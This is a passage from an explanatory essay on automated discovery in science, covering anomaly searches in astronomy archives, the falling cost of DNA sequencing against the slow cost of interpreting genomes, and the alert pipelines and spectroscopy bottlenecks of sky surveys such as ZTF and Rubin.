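Programs have also found unusual objects. In 2023 Michelle Lochner and colleagues reported a ring-shaped radio source, about 570,000 light years across, that an anomaly detection program had picked out of data from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. Its shape had no simple explanation. In 2025 two scientists at the European Space Agency, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, used a similar program to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble archive in two and a half days, which no group of volunteers could have done. They inspected the highest-ranked images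 by eye and kept more than 1,300 unusual objects, of which over 800 did not appear in the scientific literature.

The program that misfiled the twin rings had to put everything into a category that its designers had chosen. The programs in these two searches instead ranked images by how odd they were and left the decision to a person. Programs therefore seem best at searching and people at judging a short list, though how well this division works depends on the length of the list.

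*The TESS Ten Thousand Catalog* (Kostov, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light, in data from NASA's planet-hunting satellite TESS. The team had far too many stars to check and only a handful of examples for training a neural network. They trained a weak network, found stars it had misclassified with high confidence, added those to the training set with the correct labels, and trained it again, repeating the process until they had about 40,000 examples. They also rescaled the brightness measurements, which made eclipses harder for people to see but easier for the network to distinguish from stray light.

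The network flagged about 1.2 million stars. It had learned the shape of a single dip in brightness, so it also flagged dips caused by planets and noise. The team analysed about 60,000 of the stars, or 5%, using automated tests and volunteers who inspected the data. Of these, 10,001 passed every check, and 7,936 of those were new discoveries. The team published a separate list of about 900,000 high-scoring stars that nobody has checked.

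## DNA sequencing, 2001 to 2015: reading becomes cheaper than understanding

Until about 2008, genomics was limited by how much DNA scientists could sequence. The first human genome took 13 years, hundreds of researchers and about $3 billion, and for several years afterwards few laboratories could afford to sequence another. New machines then cut the cost of sequencing a genome from millions of dollars to thousands in about seven years, but the cost of interpreting one fell far more slowly.

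### Reading short fragments

No machine of that period could read a chromosome from end to end. Machines read fragments, and computers worked out where each one belonged. The older method, which Frederick Sanger developed in 1977, gave fragments of 500 to 600 letters, and the largest machines read 96 at a time. Their successors read only 75 to 150 letters per fragment, but billions of fragments at once. Machines from the company Illumina, the most widely used type, work as follows:

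1. Technicians break up DNA from many cells and fix the fragments to a flow cell, a glass plate with thin channels. An enzyme copies each fragment into a small cluster of identical strands.
2. A liquid carries the four DNA letters over the plate, each with its own coloured dye. Every strand takes up exactly one letter, because each letter has a chemical block that stops the next from attaching.
3. A camera photographs the plate, and the colour of each cluster shows which letter it took up.
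4. Another liquid removes the dye and the block, and the cycle repeats. After 100 cycles the machine has read 100 letters of every fragment.

One wash and one round of photographs serve every cluster on the plate, so fitting more clusters on it lowers the cost per letter. By 2011 an Illumina machine could read about 6 billion fragments, or 600 billion letters, in a run of 11 or 12 days. A Sanger machine read about 53,000 letters in a run of an hour or two, so the Illumina machine produced tens of thousands of times as many letters a day. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) notes that the new machines were more expensive to buy but cheaper to run per sample. This gave laboratories a reason to sequence as many samples as possible.

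### From fragments to variants

Machines misread some letters. The usual quality score is

Q = −10 log₁₀(*P*),

where *P* is the chance that a letter is wrong. A score of 20, the accepted standard for a good Sanger read, means a 1% chance. At that rate, a single pass over the genome's 3 billion letters would contain about 30 million errors. A person differs from the reference genome (the standard human sequence) at only about 3 million single letters, so the errors would outnumber the real differences ten to one. Laboratories using short fragments therefore read each position about 30 times on average. That takes 90 billion letters, or 900 million fragments of 100 letters.

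The next step, alignment, is to find where in the reference each fragment belongs. Comparing one fragment with every possible position could take 300 billion letter comparisons. A computer making a billion comparisons a second would need more than 8,000 years for all 900 million fragments. Programs such as BWA and Bowtie avoid this by building an index that lists where each short string occurs in the reference. There are about a trillion possible 20-letter strings and only 3 billion positions in the reference, so a string that matches at all will usually match in one place. The program then compares the rest of the fragment with that place alone.

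Building the index is slow but only has to be done once. Muir and colleagues found that, over 40 years, such improvements sped up alignment programs at about the rate of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years.

A *variant caller* then examines the stack of fragments over each position and decides whether the person differs from the reference there. Everyone inherits two copies of most chromosomes, so a variant on one copy should appear in about half the fragments. Suppose 30 fragments cover a position where the reference has an A, and *k* of them show a G. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of showing a G by mistake. The probability of that set of readings is

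- 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(30 − *k*) if both copies have an A
- 0.5^30, or about one in a billion, if one copy has an A and the other a G.

Three Gs are about 800 times more likely to appear if they are mistakes than if the variant is real, so they are probably mistakes. Fourteen Gs are about 10¹⁹ times more likely to appear if the variant is real, and five Gs are 12 times more likely. However, only about one position in 1,000 differs from the reference, and once that is taken into account, five Gs are more likely to be mistakes by about 80 to 1.

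The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. Parts of the genome are nearly identical to other parts, so an aligner may put many fragments in the wrong place, all showing the same false G. More readings would then only make the error look more certain, as with the Galaxy Zoo volunteers who favoured the anticlockwise button.

A typical human genome yields about 3 million single-letter variants, 300,000 small insertions and deletions, and 1,500 larger rearrangements. The list takes up less than 200 megabytes, compared with about 300 gigabytes for the aligned fragments.

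### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked how much the sequencing centres it funds spend on each genome. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* (2026) reproduces the series, and DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives its last value, $525. The 2015 figure below is from Muir and colleagues. The right-hand column shows what the cost would have been if it had only halved every two years.

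| Date | NHGRI's cost per genome | Cost if it had followed Moore's law from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| January 2008 | About $3 million | About $11 million |
| 2015 | $4,200 | About $800,000 |
| 2022 | $525 | About $74,000 |

Between 2008 and 2015 the cost of DNA sequencing halved about every nine months. From 2015 to 2022 it halved three times in seven years, which was close to the pace of Moore's law again.

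The cost trend broke in January 2008, when the centres' figures switched from Sanger machines to the new ones. From then on, NHGRI estimated the cost of re-sequencing, in which an existing reference guides the alignment, and assumed 30 readings of each position rather than six. The cost per genome fell steeply even though each genome now required five times as many letters. Sequencing a species that has no reference would take more sequencing data.

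The series ends in 2022, and the copy in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) still ended there in July 2026. Manufacturers quote lower prices. *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health* (2023) cites $100 per genome from Ultima Genomics in 2022, and DataHub credits Illumina with $200 a year later. Such prices often include fewer costs than NHGRI's. In Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010), David Dooling of Washington University pointed out that the cost of the Human Genome Project had included instruments, staff, overheads and computing, whereas the "$1,000 genome" covered only flow cells and chemicals.

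NHGRI's sequencing cost estimates include staff, chemicals, machines (spread over three years), overheads, initial data processing and submission of the data to a public database. They exclude alignment, variant calling, interpretation, software development and computer equipment. The famous graph of falling costs therefore covers the cost of measurement but almost none of the cost of analysis.

### The $100,000 analysis

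In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis helped to organise a meeting on personal genomes at Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State. Several speakers had used sequencing to find the cause of a patient's disease. All of them stressed how quickly they could now produce the data, but they also listed the many people needed to work on the results, including computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, physicians, research nurses and genetic counsellors. Mardis doubted that hospitals could assemble such a "dream team" for every patient. The cost of the team seemed unlikely to fall even if sequencing kept getting cheaper, and she asked, without giving a calculation, whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis.

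*The cost of doing sequencing* (2010), a post on the blog ddgenome, gives a far lower figure. It puts computing, storage and staff time at about $2,300 per genome, some 10% of the cost of producing the data. Disk space accounted for $1,000 of this and computing time for less than $150. A later ddgenome post, *Congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (2012), argues that the $100,000 figure confused research with medicine. A research project tries to learn something new about a disease, which can cost almost any amount. A clinic needs to check only the dozens to hundreds of findings that doctors can act on, which should cost no more than $100. This clinical analysis would be cheap because it ignored most of the genome, and the post concedes that "we know precious little about how the genome works".

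Andrea Sboner and colleagues at Yale University priced each step separately in *The real cost of sequencing* (2011), a title Muir's group later reused. The figures below come from the 2011 paper and are for one human genome.

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the sample | From about $100 | Hours to days |
| Sequencing | About $6,500 | 11 to 12 days |
| Storing and aligning the data | About $40 | Half a day |
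| Calling variants | Up to about $75 | About two days |
| Further analysis and interpretation | More than $100,000 | Months |

On these figures, free sequencing would have cut the total by only about 6%, and free computing by about 0.1%. Sboner's group did not break down the last row and said staff costs were hard to quantify. Its figure is plausible for a research project, since five people each paid $80,000 a year would cost $100,000 for three months.

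They reasoned that interpretation had three parts, none of which anyone could automate. Specialists had to identify the variants they could trust, estimate what each did, and work out which was connected with the patient's condition. Testing the answer in cells or animals often took weeks or months. Sboner's group expected sample collection and interpretation to take up a larger share of a project's cost by about 2020.

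*The complete costs of genome sequencing* (2019) put the full cost of a rare-disease case, which involved sequencing three people, at £7,050 in a British hospital laboratory. Sequencing consumables made up 68% to 72% of that, so measurement was still the largest expense. This counts against the prediction for routine clinical work, but it fits the blog's distinction. A laboratory that looks for known causes of disease can finish quickly, whether or not it finds one, and its accounts do not include the cost of discovering unknown causes.

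### The flood forecast for 2025

The other worry was that there would be too much data to store and process. In *Big Data* (2015), Stephens, Lee and colleagues compared the projected data demands of genomics, astronomy, YouTube and Twitter in 2025. They left particle physics out of the full comparison because its detectors discard most data almost at once, and they thought genomics might have to do the same.

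| Projection for 2025 | New data to store each year |
|---|---|
| Genomics | 2 to 40 exabytes |
| YouTube | 1 to 2 exabytes |
| Astronomy | 1 exabyte |
| Twitter | 1 to 17 petabytes |

Stephens and colleagues based their forecast on past growth in DNA sequencing. The world's machines could produce 35 petabases (35 million billion letters) a year, and the amount of sequence produced had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, they expected output to approach one zettabase, or a million petabases, a year by 2025. They also gave two slower scenarios. From the same start, doubling every 12 months gives about 36,000 petabases a year, and doubling every 18 months gives about 3,600, less than 1% of the zettabase forecast. They thought that between 100 million and 2 billion people might have had their genomes sequenced by 2025.

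The archives are far below those numbers. The European Nucleotide Archive, which exchanges data with its American and Japanese counterparts, held 108 petabases in January 2025, 67 of them public, according to *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that the total now doubles only about every 45 months. The American archive held 3.6 petabases in 2015, which implies an average doubling time of about 23 months over the decade.

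Scientists deposit only part of the sequence they produce, so the archives understate total output. But even if only 1% had been deposited, the total ever produced would be about 11,000 petabases, roughly a ninetieth of what Stephens and colleagues projected for 2025 alone.

The storage forecast was also much too high. *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025* reports that the institute, which runs the archive, received about 16 petabytes of data of all kinds in 2024. The low end of the forecast was 125 times that amount. China's national sequence archive held 16.3 petabytes in total, according to AZoLifeSciences' *CNSA Advances Open Biological Data Infrastructure at Petabyte Scale* (2025). The forecast covered storage worldwide, including private collections, but those would have to be enormous to close the gap.

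No complete count of sequenced human genomes exists, because hospitals, companies and national programmes keep many of them private. The European archive holds 108 petabases, enough for 1.2 million human genomes at 90 billion letters each, but much of it comes from other species. UK Biobank, one of the largest collections, has about 490,000 genomes. Reaching even the lower forecast of 100 million would take about 200 collections of that size.

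Price probably explains much of the shortfall. Stephens and colleagues put the cost of a genome in 2015 at about $1,000, lower than NHGRI's figure, and wrote that sequencing hundreds of millions of people would require the cost to fall by at least another factor of 10 to 100. By 2022 the cost at NHGRI's centres had fallen only to $525. At that price, 100 million genomes would cost more than $50 billion.

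### Computing gets easier

The warnings of 2010 to 2015 often conflated two problems. One was computing, which covers storing the data, aligning the fragments and calling the variants. The other was working out what a variant does to the person who carries it.

Computing was a small part of the cost even in Sboner's table. It then got easier, partly because there was less data than Stephens and colleagues expected and partly because programs and hardware improved. Their projection implied about 1,000 processor-hours to call the variants in one genome. Nvidia says its Parabricks software, which runs alignment and variant calling on graphics chips, takes well under an hour on one server.

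Programs that learn from examples made variant calling more accurate. The best known is DeepVariant, which Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published in 2018. It first lists every position where a few fragments disagree with the reference. It then turns the stack of fragments at each position into something like a picture, with a row for each fragment and colours representing the letters, their quality scores and other properties. A convolutional neural network, the type that Galaxy Zoo's programmers used on galaxies, decides whether neither, one or both copies of the chromosome differ from the reference.

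The network was trained on human genomes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sequenced with several different technologies, so the right answer was known for most positions. It can learn what false variants look like, including the shared mistakes that the simple formula treats as independent. An early version won the award for single-letter variants in a contest that the US Food and Drug Administration ran in 2016. The reference answers left out many of the most repetitive parts of the genome, where mistakes are most common, so high scores overstate accuracy across the whole genome. Even a caller that is right on 99.9% of 3 million variants makes about 3,000 mistakes per person.

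Searching the archives has also become cheaper. Until recently, researchers looking for a particular sequence had to pick likely data sets from their descriptions and download them. MetaGraph, a program by Karasikov and colleagues, cuts sequences into short overlapping strings, stores each distinct string once and lists the samples that contain it. Because the same strings recur so often, an index of all 67 public petabases should take up about 223 terabytes, which would fit on hard drives costing about $2,500. That size is an extrapolation, since the team's own indexes cover about 4.8 petabases of raw sequence. A small search would cost around $100. For comparison, a single project that Lockwood (2014) describes in *The $1000 Genome* needed 330 terabytes at its peak, about $100,000 worth of the faster storage such work requires.

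*The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) still calls scale a central challenge, and users downloaded 52 petabytes from the archive in 12 months. *ENflorA* (2026) identifies a newer bottleneck, which is that large projects can no longer manually describe each sample and submit it in a standard format.

### Meaning does not

DeepVariant classifies variants into three possible genotypes, but it does not determine whether a variant matters. In 2010 Mardis wrote that biologists had comprehensive knowledge of the proteins made by relatively few genes and of how mutations affect them. Better computing could not supply the missing knowledge, because nobody had yet done the experiments or compared enough patients.

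In 2013, Yaping Yang and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston reported sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome in 250 people with suspected genetic disorders, most of them children with neurological problems. They found the cause in 62, or 25%. The other 188 also had readable sequences and lists of variants, but no identified cause. Some may have had disorders that were not genetic, or a cause outside the parts that the laboratory sequenced. Others had variants of uncertain significance.

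The children with the *RNU4-2* disorder went undiagnosed for both reasons. The gene makes no protein, so tests like Yang's would usually have skipped it. Whole-genome sequencing did capture the extra letter, but before 2024 a doctor who saw it had no evidence that it was harmful. Chen and colleagues had to compare patients with unaffected people to get that evidence, and De Jonghe and colleagues had to test the gene's other variants in living cells.

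## Sky alerts, 2009 to 2026: automatic sorting meets a shortage of spectra

Astronomers who search for exploding stars know that a spectrum would identify most of the candidates they find. They are better placed than doctors who cannot interpret a patient's genetic variant, who usually need evidence that nobody has gathered yet. Since 2009 astronomers have automated most of the steps that lead up to a spectrum, and they now find far more objects than their spectrographs can observe.

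The Palomar telescope that took SKICAT's photographic plates later received an electronic camera. In 2009 astronomers started using it for the Palomar Transient Factory, a survey that photographed the same parts of the sky repeatedly to catch anything that changed. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) began on the same telescope in 2018, with a camera that covers 47 square degrees at a time, more than 200 times the area of the full Moon.

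### How a telescope makes an alert

A survey subtracts a reference image, called a *template*, from each new picture. Software builds the template by combining earlier images taken through the same colour filter.

The atmosphere complicates the subtraction because it blurs every image by a different amount. If the air is unusually steady, a star looks sharper than it does in the template, and a plain subtraction leaves a bright dot inside a dark ring although the star has not changed. The software therefore works out the blurring, K, that makes the template's stars look like those in the new image, and calculates

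difference = new image − (template blurred by K).

Suppose a distant galaxy contributes 5,000 units of light to the template and 5,300 to the new image, and the random noise in the difference is 50 units. The 300-unit difference is six times the noise, above the usual threshold of five, so the software issues an alert. The galaxy has become only 6% brighter, a change that a person comparing the two images would probably miss.

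An alert is a packet of data. Rubin Observatory (2026) describes packets that, like ZTF's, contain three small images, usually 30 pixels on a side. They also contain the new measurement and any others made at the same position in the previous 12 months, so a person or a program can judge the object without searching the observatory's database. The observatory, in Chile, takes an image about every 40 seconds and sends it to California for processing, and the alerts go out within two minutes.

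### Real and bogus

Rubin's astronomers write that, after subtraction, false detections can outnumber real ones by about ten to one. Some come from cosmic rays hitting the camera, others from slight misalignment of the two images or from faults in the electronics. Random noise also pushes about one pixel in 3.5 million over the five-sigma threshold. A Rubin image has 3.2 billion pixels, so noise alone would produce some 900 of these in every image if the pixels were independent. The true number is lower because neighbouring pixels share much of their noise.

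Astronomers remove the false detections with a *real/bogus classifier*, which learns from examples that people have labelled as real changes or flaws. Early versions combined many decision trees and used measurements that astronomers chose. Newer ones are neural networks that work directly on the pixels of the cut-outs. Rehemtulla and colleagues report accuracies above 99%.

Suppose a night produces 100,000 real detections and a million false ones, and that the classifier is right 99% of the time on both. It keeps 99,000 real detections and 10,000 false ones, so the false share falls from 91% to 9%, but 10,000 false detections are still too many for people to remove by hand. Researchers also have to retrain the classifier for each new camera, and they usually spend a lot of time labelling examples. They can shorten this work with *domain adaptation*, a set of methods for applying what a program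 learned from one survey to another.

Even a perfect real/bogus classifier would leave a long list of alerts, because most real changes in the sky are ordinary. Asteroids move, many stars vary in brightness, and so do the cores of galaxies whose black holes are pulling in gas.

### Brokers and filters

The alerts then go to *brokers*, services that add information and pass on the ones a particular astronomer wants. Brokers compare each alert's position with catalogues of known stars and galaxies, and many also run their own classifiers. ANTARES, an American broker, lets astronomers write their own filters, while ALeRCE, from Chile, and Fink, from France, offer classifiers for particular kinds of object.

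A filter is a fixed list of conditions. A supernova filter might reject any alert that coincides with a catalogued star or comes from an image taken through turbulent air. Another might keep only objects that are fading fast. Filters run quickly and are easy to understand, but a badly chosen condition removes the same kind of object every time.

Rubin sends its full stream to only seven brokers because the packets are large and the connection out of its data centre is limited. Other services can get the alerts from those seven. Rehemtulla and colleagues think many brokers now duplicate one another's work and would do better to specialise.

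### A supernova that nobody looked at

The most complete automation so far belongs to the Bright Transient Survey, a project that uses ZTF to find and classify transients brighter than magnitude 18.5. Astronomers' magnitudes run backwards, so an object five magnitudes higher is 100 times fainter. The work goes through these steps:

1. A broker, Kowalski, adds classifier scores and catalogue matches to ZTF's alerts, and a filter reduces them to transient candidates.
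2. SkyPortal, the web platform where the team keeps its data, checks whether a candidate meets the criteria of the classifier BTSbot.
3. If it does, SkyPortal reports the object to the Transient Name Server, astronomy's official register of new transients, and requests a spectrum.
4. The SED Machine, a spectrograph on a robotic 60-inch telescope at Palomar, observes the object, and software converts the raw data into a spectrum.
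5. A program, SNIascore, examines the spectrum. If it is confident that the object is a type Ia supernova, the computer posts that classification to the register. (A type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a small star.)

The numbers shrink quickly along the way.

| Point in the chain | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Alerts from ZTF | 100,000 to 1 million a night |
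| Candidates after the filter | 50 a night |
| Objects that BTSbot selected, October 2023 | 10 a night |
| Type Ia supernovae discovered, classified and published with no human action | At least one every four days |

In October 2023, SN 2023tyk became the first supernova to pass through the whole chain without human action. By late 2025, BTSbot had triggered observations of more than 200 further type Ia supernovae that SNIascore then classified, which gives the rate in the last row. That rate is much lower than BTSbot's ten a night, partly because SNIascore identifies only one type of supernova and posts a result only when its confidence is high. People still classify many of the others.

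More than five years passed between the start of the survey and SN 2023tyk. Rehemtulla and colleagues say that no single group could have built the system. It needed both astronomers who specialised in machine learning and software engineers who could connect telescopes, databases and programs that different teams had written. They also say that astronomy offers such engineers very few stable jobs.

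The system saved some labour, but checking 50 candidates at a minute each takes less than an hour, and the larger gain was in speed. BTSbot-nearby, the program that found SN 2024jlf, later sent a request to the Swift space telescope to observe another supernova, SN 2025qtt, and Swift began observing six minutes after the program found it. Astronomers who follow up collisions between neutron stars often still rely on telephone calls that wake them at night.

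The survey could automate its spectra because it chose objects bright enough for a 60-inch telescope. Its filter and brightness limit kept the number of requests close to what one small telescope could handle. The Rubin Observatory finds mostly faint objects, and in much larger numbers.

### Seven million alerts a night

Rubin began sending test alerts to brokers in September 2025 and public ones on 24 February 2026. Its ten-year survey began on the night of 29 June. The observatory announced in *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (2026) that it had finished tuning the system and moved to routine operation, although engineers would keep working on image quality for the next year.

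The observatory expects as many as seven million alerts a night from about a thousand images, or some 7,000 per image. Early output was well below that. When the survey started, Phil Marshall, Rubin's deputy director of operations, spoke of millions of alerts over the previous couple of months. One reason for the shortfall was that the software has to subtract a template from each new image, and many templates did not exist yet. An undated status page from Rubin Observatory lists templates for 1,444 square degrees, about 7% of the southern half of the sky, in the best-covered colour filter and for only 25 square degrees in the worst. Rubin's images from about six weeks of early observing nevertheless revealed more than 11,000 new asteroids.

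People outside the project cannot yet judge how good the alerts are. The observatory's draft paper on the alert system, dated June 2026, has headings for the purity, completeness and delay of the alerts but no results under them. The observatory's astronomers also warn that alerts from the first months do not represent normal performance.

A person who looked at one alert every ten seconds for eight hours without a break would see 2,880. Going through seven million alerts a night would therefore take about 2,430 people, every night for ten years.

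Filters greatly reduce the number of alerts, and how many are left for people depends on how good the filters are. Freeburn, Andreoni and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and photometric classification of extragalactic transients*, tried filtering the first data that Rubin released, which a smaller test camera had taken in late 2024, to find supernovae in three fields.

| After this step | Objects left |
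|---|---|
| Software subtracted the templates | 369,644 |
| Kept objects with enough detections and a brightness change of more than 10% | 3,038 |
| Removed known quasars and asteroids | 2,964 |
| Removed stars and bright galaxy cores | 1,068 |
| Removed other objects at the centres of galaxies | 965 |
| Inspected the rest by eye | 11 |

Simple rules removed 99.7% of the objects. People then rejected 954 of the remaining 965, because the image subtraction had gone wrong or the object did not visibly brighten or fade over about 30 days. Checking all 965 at ten seconds each would take less than three hours. But the three fields together cover only about 1.3 square degrees, roughly a seventh of one image from Rubin's main camera.

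Freeburn and colleagues estimate that the rule discarding objects near the centres of galaxies also removed about one supernova in eight. Their simulation of the same observations predicted about 12 type Ia supernovae, but they found six. They attribute the shortfall mainly to the templates, which the observatory had built from images taken during the same weeks. Some supernovae were already in the templates, so subtracting the templates removed part of their light. This problem should shrink as Rubin collects better templates.

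The next instrument may produce over ten times as many alerts. The Argus Array, which a team at the University of North Carolina is developing, will combine some 1,200 small telescopes and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *The Sky That Never Blinks*, watch the whole visible sky every second. *Для телескопа Argus разрабатывают ИИ-систему обработки 100 млн астрономических событий за ночь*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a planned 100 million alerts a night, with first observations expected in 2027. The full array is still some way off. The project's site describes a prototype with 38 telescopes, which ran from 2022 to 2024, and one with six, which began in 2025.

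The iXBT article also gives a raw data rate of about 2,000 gigabits a second. Over an eight-hour night that comes to about 7 petabytes, some 700 times what Rubin collects. Astronomers have so far been able to keep their images, but storing all of those from Argus would be very expensive. A team led by the University of Minnesota is writing software for Argus that will apply quick tests to every alert and slower tests only to the promising ones, much as a collider's trigger does.

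### Why spectra are slow

Sorting therefore works fairly well, at least for familiar objects, but confirmation lags behind. Hall, Palmese and colleagues (2026), in *The DESI Transients Survey*, found that only about 12% of the transients on the Transient Name Server have a classification. About 40% have no public brightness measurements either, so other astronomers can't use those to attempt a classification.

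Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT*, put the share of new transients that get a spectrum lower, at a few per cent, but their other figures suggest a share closer to 12%. They count about 120,000 reports from 2020 to 2024, or 24,000 a year, and say that the dedicated programmes classify a few thousand a year.

Rubin will widen the gap between discoveries and spectra. Magill, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, expect it to discover about a million supernovae a year, and astronomers to get spectra for only a few per cent of its objects. Even that would require new instruments, because it would mean tens of thousands of spectra a year, several times what present programmes manage.

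A spectrum takes much longer than an image because a spectrograph spreads an object's light over hundreds or thousands of wavelengths, and each of them receives only a small part of it. The night sky also glows, and the glow outshines a faint object. If the object supplies *F* units of light a second and the sky *B*, then after *t* seconds the signal is *F* × *t* and the random noise is about √(*B* × *t*), so

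signal / noise = (*F* / √*B*) × √*t*.

An object half as bright needs four times the exposure for an equally clear spectrum, and one a tenth as bright needs 100 times.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a 4-metre telescope in Arizona, takes exposures of 15 to 20 minutes in dark conditions, and Hall and colleagues could classify transients down to about magnitude 22.5. Rubin detects objects down to about 24.5 in a single visit, which is two magnitudes, or 6.3 times, fainter. By the formula, a similar spectrum of such an object would take about 40 times as long, or 10 to 13 hours. Few supernovae would justify more than a whole night on a large telescope, and the supernova would change during the observation.

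Most spectrographs also observe one object at a time, whereas a Rubin image covers 9.6 square degrees of sky. DESI is an exception. Small robots point its 5,000 optical fibres at different objects, and it can observe 100,000 galaxies in a night. But its main job is to map the universe, so transients get only the spare fibres, and only if they lie in the part of the sky that DESI is observing. Hall and colleagues classified more than 250 transients with DESI, some from old spectra that included a supernova by chance. They expect to classify about 1,000 a year now that Rubin is running, or one for every thousand supernovae that Rubin should find.

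*The Via Project* (Abdelaziz, Aganze and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to put identical instruments on two 6.5-metre telescopes, one in each hemisphere, from 2027. Each instrument will have 36 fibres for faint objects and should reach about magnitude 24. The project aims to observe thousands of Rubin's transients over five years. The European 4MOST instrument in Chile will also place many fibres at once. These instruments will substantially increase the number of spectra, but by less than the tenfold or greater increase in discoveries from Rubin.

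### What better sorting can still gain

A better classifier can reduce the number of spectra that astronomers waste, but it does not increase the number they can take. The number of useful spectra is the number taken multiplied by the purity of the selection. BTSbot's purity was already 93%, so a perfect classifier would have yielded at most 7.5% more useful spectra from the same telescope time (1 / 0.93 = 1.075). Better scheduling, which AI agents are starting to help with, can shorten the time between exposures but not the exposures themselves.

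The possible gain is larger for fainter objects, where the selection is less pure. Magill and colleagues worry most about galaxies with active black holes, whose flickering can push them repeatedly above Rubin's detection limit. Many will be too faint to appear in existing catalogues, so a filter cannot remove these by position. The researchers instead compare the brightness of a new detection with the earlier average at that position and with how much the brightness used to vary. A supernova is far brighter than the earlier average at a position that varied little, whereas an active galaxy has usually been flickering all along. The researchers chose this simple rule over machine learning because estimating how often stars explode requires knowing which kinds of explosion the selection misses, and that is hard to work out for a neural network.

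Astronomers can also reuse old spectra. Lee and colleagues built a program that checks the Transient Name Server every hour and looks for each new object's host galaxy among 22 million spectra that DESI has taken. Astronomers can use the galaxy's distance to calculate the explosion's true brightness. In 2025 this method picked out SN 2025wny within hours of its report because the supernova was far too bright for its apparent distance. A gravitational lens in front of it was magnifying its light.

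The program found a host galaxy with a spectrum for 15% of the transients in older reports. In a test on supernovae with known distances, it chose the wrong galaxy in 0.4% of cases. Ambiguous cases still go to a person, who presses a single key to decide whether the object deserves further observation.

### Classifying from brightness alone

Astronomers can answer many questions without a spectrum of every object, which is the strongest reply to worries about the shortage. They can measure how a supernova's brightness rises and falls through several colour filters and compare the resulting *light curve* with those of known types. A type Ia supernova brightens and fades fairly smoothly over some weeks, while some explosions of massive stars stay at nearly constant brightness for a couple of months before they fade. According to Rehemtulla and colleagues, programs that sort supernovae in this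 way already produce samples pure enough for very sensitive measurements in cosmology.

Type Ia supernovae all reach nearly the same true brightness, so astronomers use them to measure distances and the expansion of the universe. A few misclassified objects have little effect on these measurements. If 2% of a sample were actually other supernovae one magnitude fainter, the average would be off by only 0.02 magnitudes, or about 2% in brightness, and astronomers can correct for part of that by giving less weight to doubtful objects. In 2024 the Dark Energy Survey published a measurement using about 1,600 supernovae that it had classified from their light curves. It still needed spectra of the host galaxies to work out how fast they were receding, but it could take those after the supernovae had faded.

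Rubin should supply about 400,000 such type Ia supernovae. A shortage of supernova spectra is a nuisance for this kind of research but need not be a bottleneck.

Light curves are much less reliable for a single object. Freeburn and colleagues had no spectra for any of their 11 transients, so they used a program that scores each possible type. One object, 2024aigv, scored 33% for type Ia, 31% for an explosion inside a shell of gas and 29% for a star that had lost its outer layers. They labelled it type Ia because that type scored highest. The program was also trained on ZTF's supernovae, which are nearer and brighter than most of Rubin's.

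Suitable training data are generally hard to get. Before Rubin started, there were no Rubin light curves to learn from, so developers simulated them. In one contest, PLAsTiCC, competitors classified 3.5 million simulated objects. Magill, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *MALLORN*, point out that some of those simulations used rough formulas, so a program that does well on them may do badly on the real sky. Rehemtulla and colleagues criticise most research in this area on similar grounds, because simulations leave out many of the irregularities of a live alert stream and each team tests its program on slightly different data, which makes fair comparison nearly impossible.

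The MALLORN team started instead from real ZTF observations, including 64 stars torn apart by black holes. These events are rare and astronomers know of a few hundred at most, though Rubin may detect thousands a year. The researchers calculated how each object would look to Rubin from further away. They moved it to the distance at which it would be as far above Rubin's detection limit as it had been above ZTF's:

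new distance ≈ old distance × √(ZTF's faintest detectable brightness / Rubin's faintest detectable brightness).

Rubin can see objects about 44 times fainter (4.1 magnitudes) than ZTF can, so the simulation placed each object about 6.6 times further away. It then sampled each one on the nights when Rubin might observe it, which produced 10,178 artificial light curves. These are more realistic than curves generated from formulas, but all the torn-apart stars among them are based on the same 64 real ones. Those 64 were bright enough for ZTF to detect, and astronomers had already identified them. If faint or distant events behave differently, a program trained on these curves would not have learned the difference.

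### Finding what nobody has described

Astronomers who use anomaly detection to look for new kinds of object have more time than CMS's anomaly triggers, because they can search stored data and show the results to an expert. An expert is needed because most of the anomalies a program flags are of no interest.

SNAD, a team of mostly Russian and French researchers, found that 68% of the unusual light curves in one of its searches came from flaws in the images or the processing (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026, *SNAD*). The team therefore calls anything a program flags an "outlier" and reserves "anomaly" for objects of scientific interest. Which outliers count as anomalies depends on the expert, because a supernova specialist may pass over a strange pulsating star that a specialist in such stars would notice immediately.

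One common method, the isolation forest, splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen property, then splits each part again until every object is alone. An odd object takes fewer splits to isolate than an ordinary one, which sits among many similar objects. The program repeats this many times and scores each object by the average number of splits needed to isolate it.

SNAD then shows an expert the object with the best score. If the expert rejects it, the program gives less weight to the cuts that had isolated it, and similar objects drop down the list. The team searched 26.5 million ZTF light curves this way. Its experts looked at 2,100 of them, 30 from each of the 70 areas of sky, and found that 104, about one in 20, looked like supernovae. Of these, 57 were new to the register. Some supernova candidates in the team's catalogue had not appeared in ZTF's own alerts.

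Users of Michelle Lochner's program Astronomaly, which found the ring-shaped radio source in the MeerKAT data, rate some objects by how interesting they are, and the program predicts ratings for the rest. Lochner (2026) explains in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* that the results depend heavily on which properties of the objects the program is given. An early version described galaxies by their shape, so it could not have detected one with an ordinary shape but a bizarre colour.

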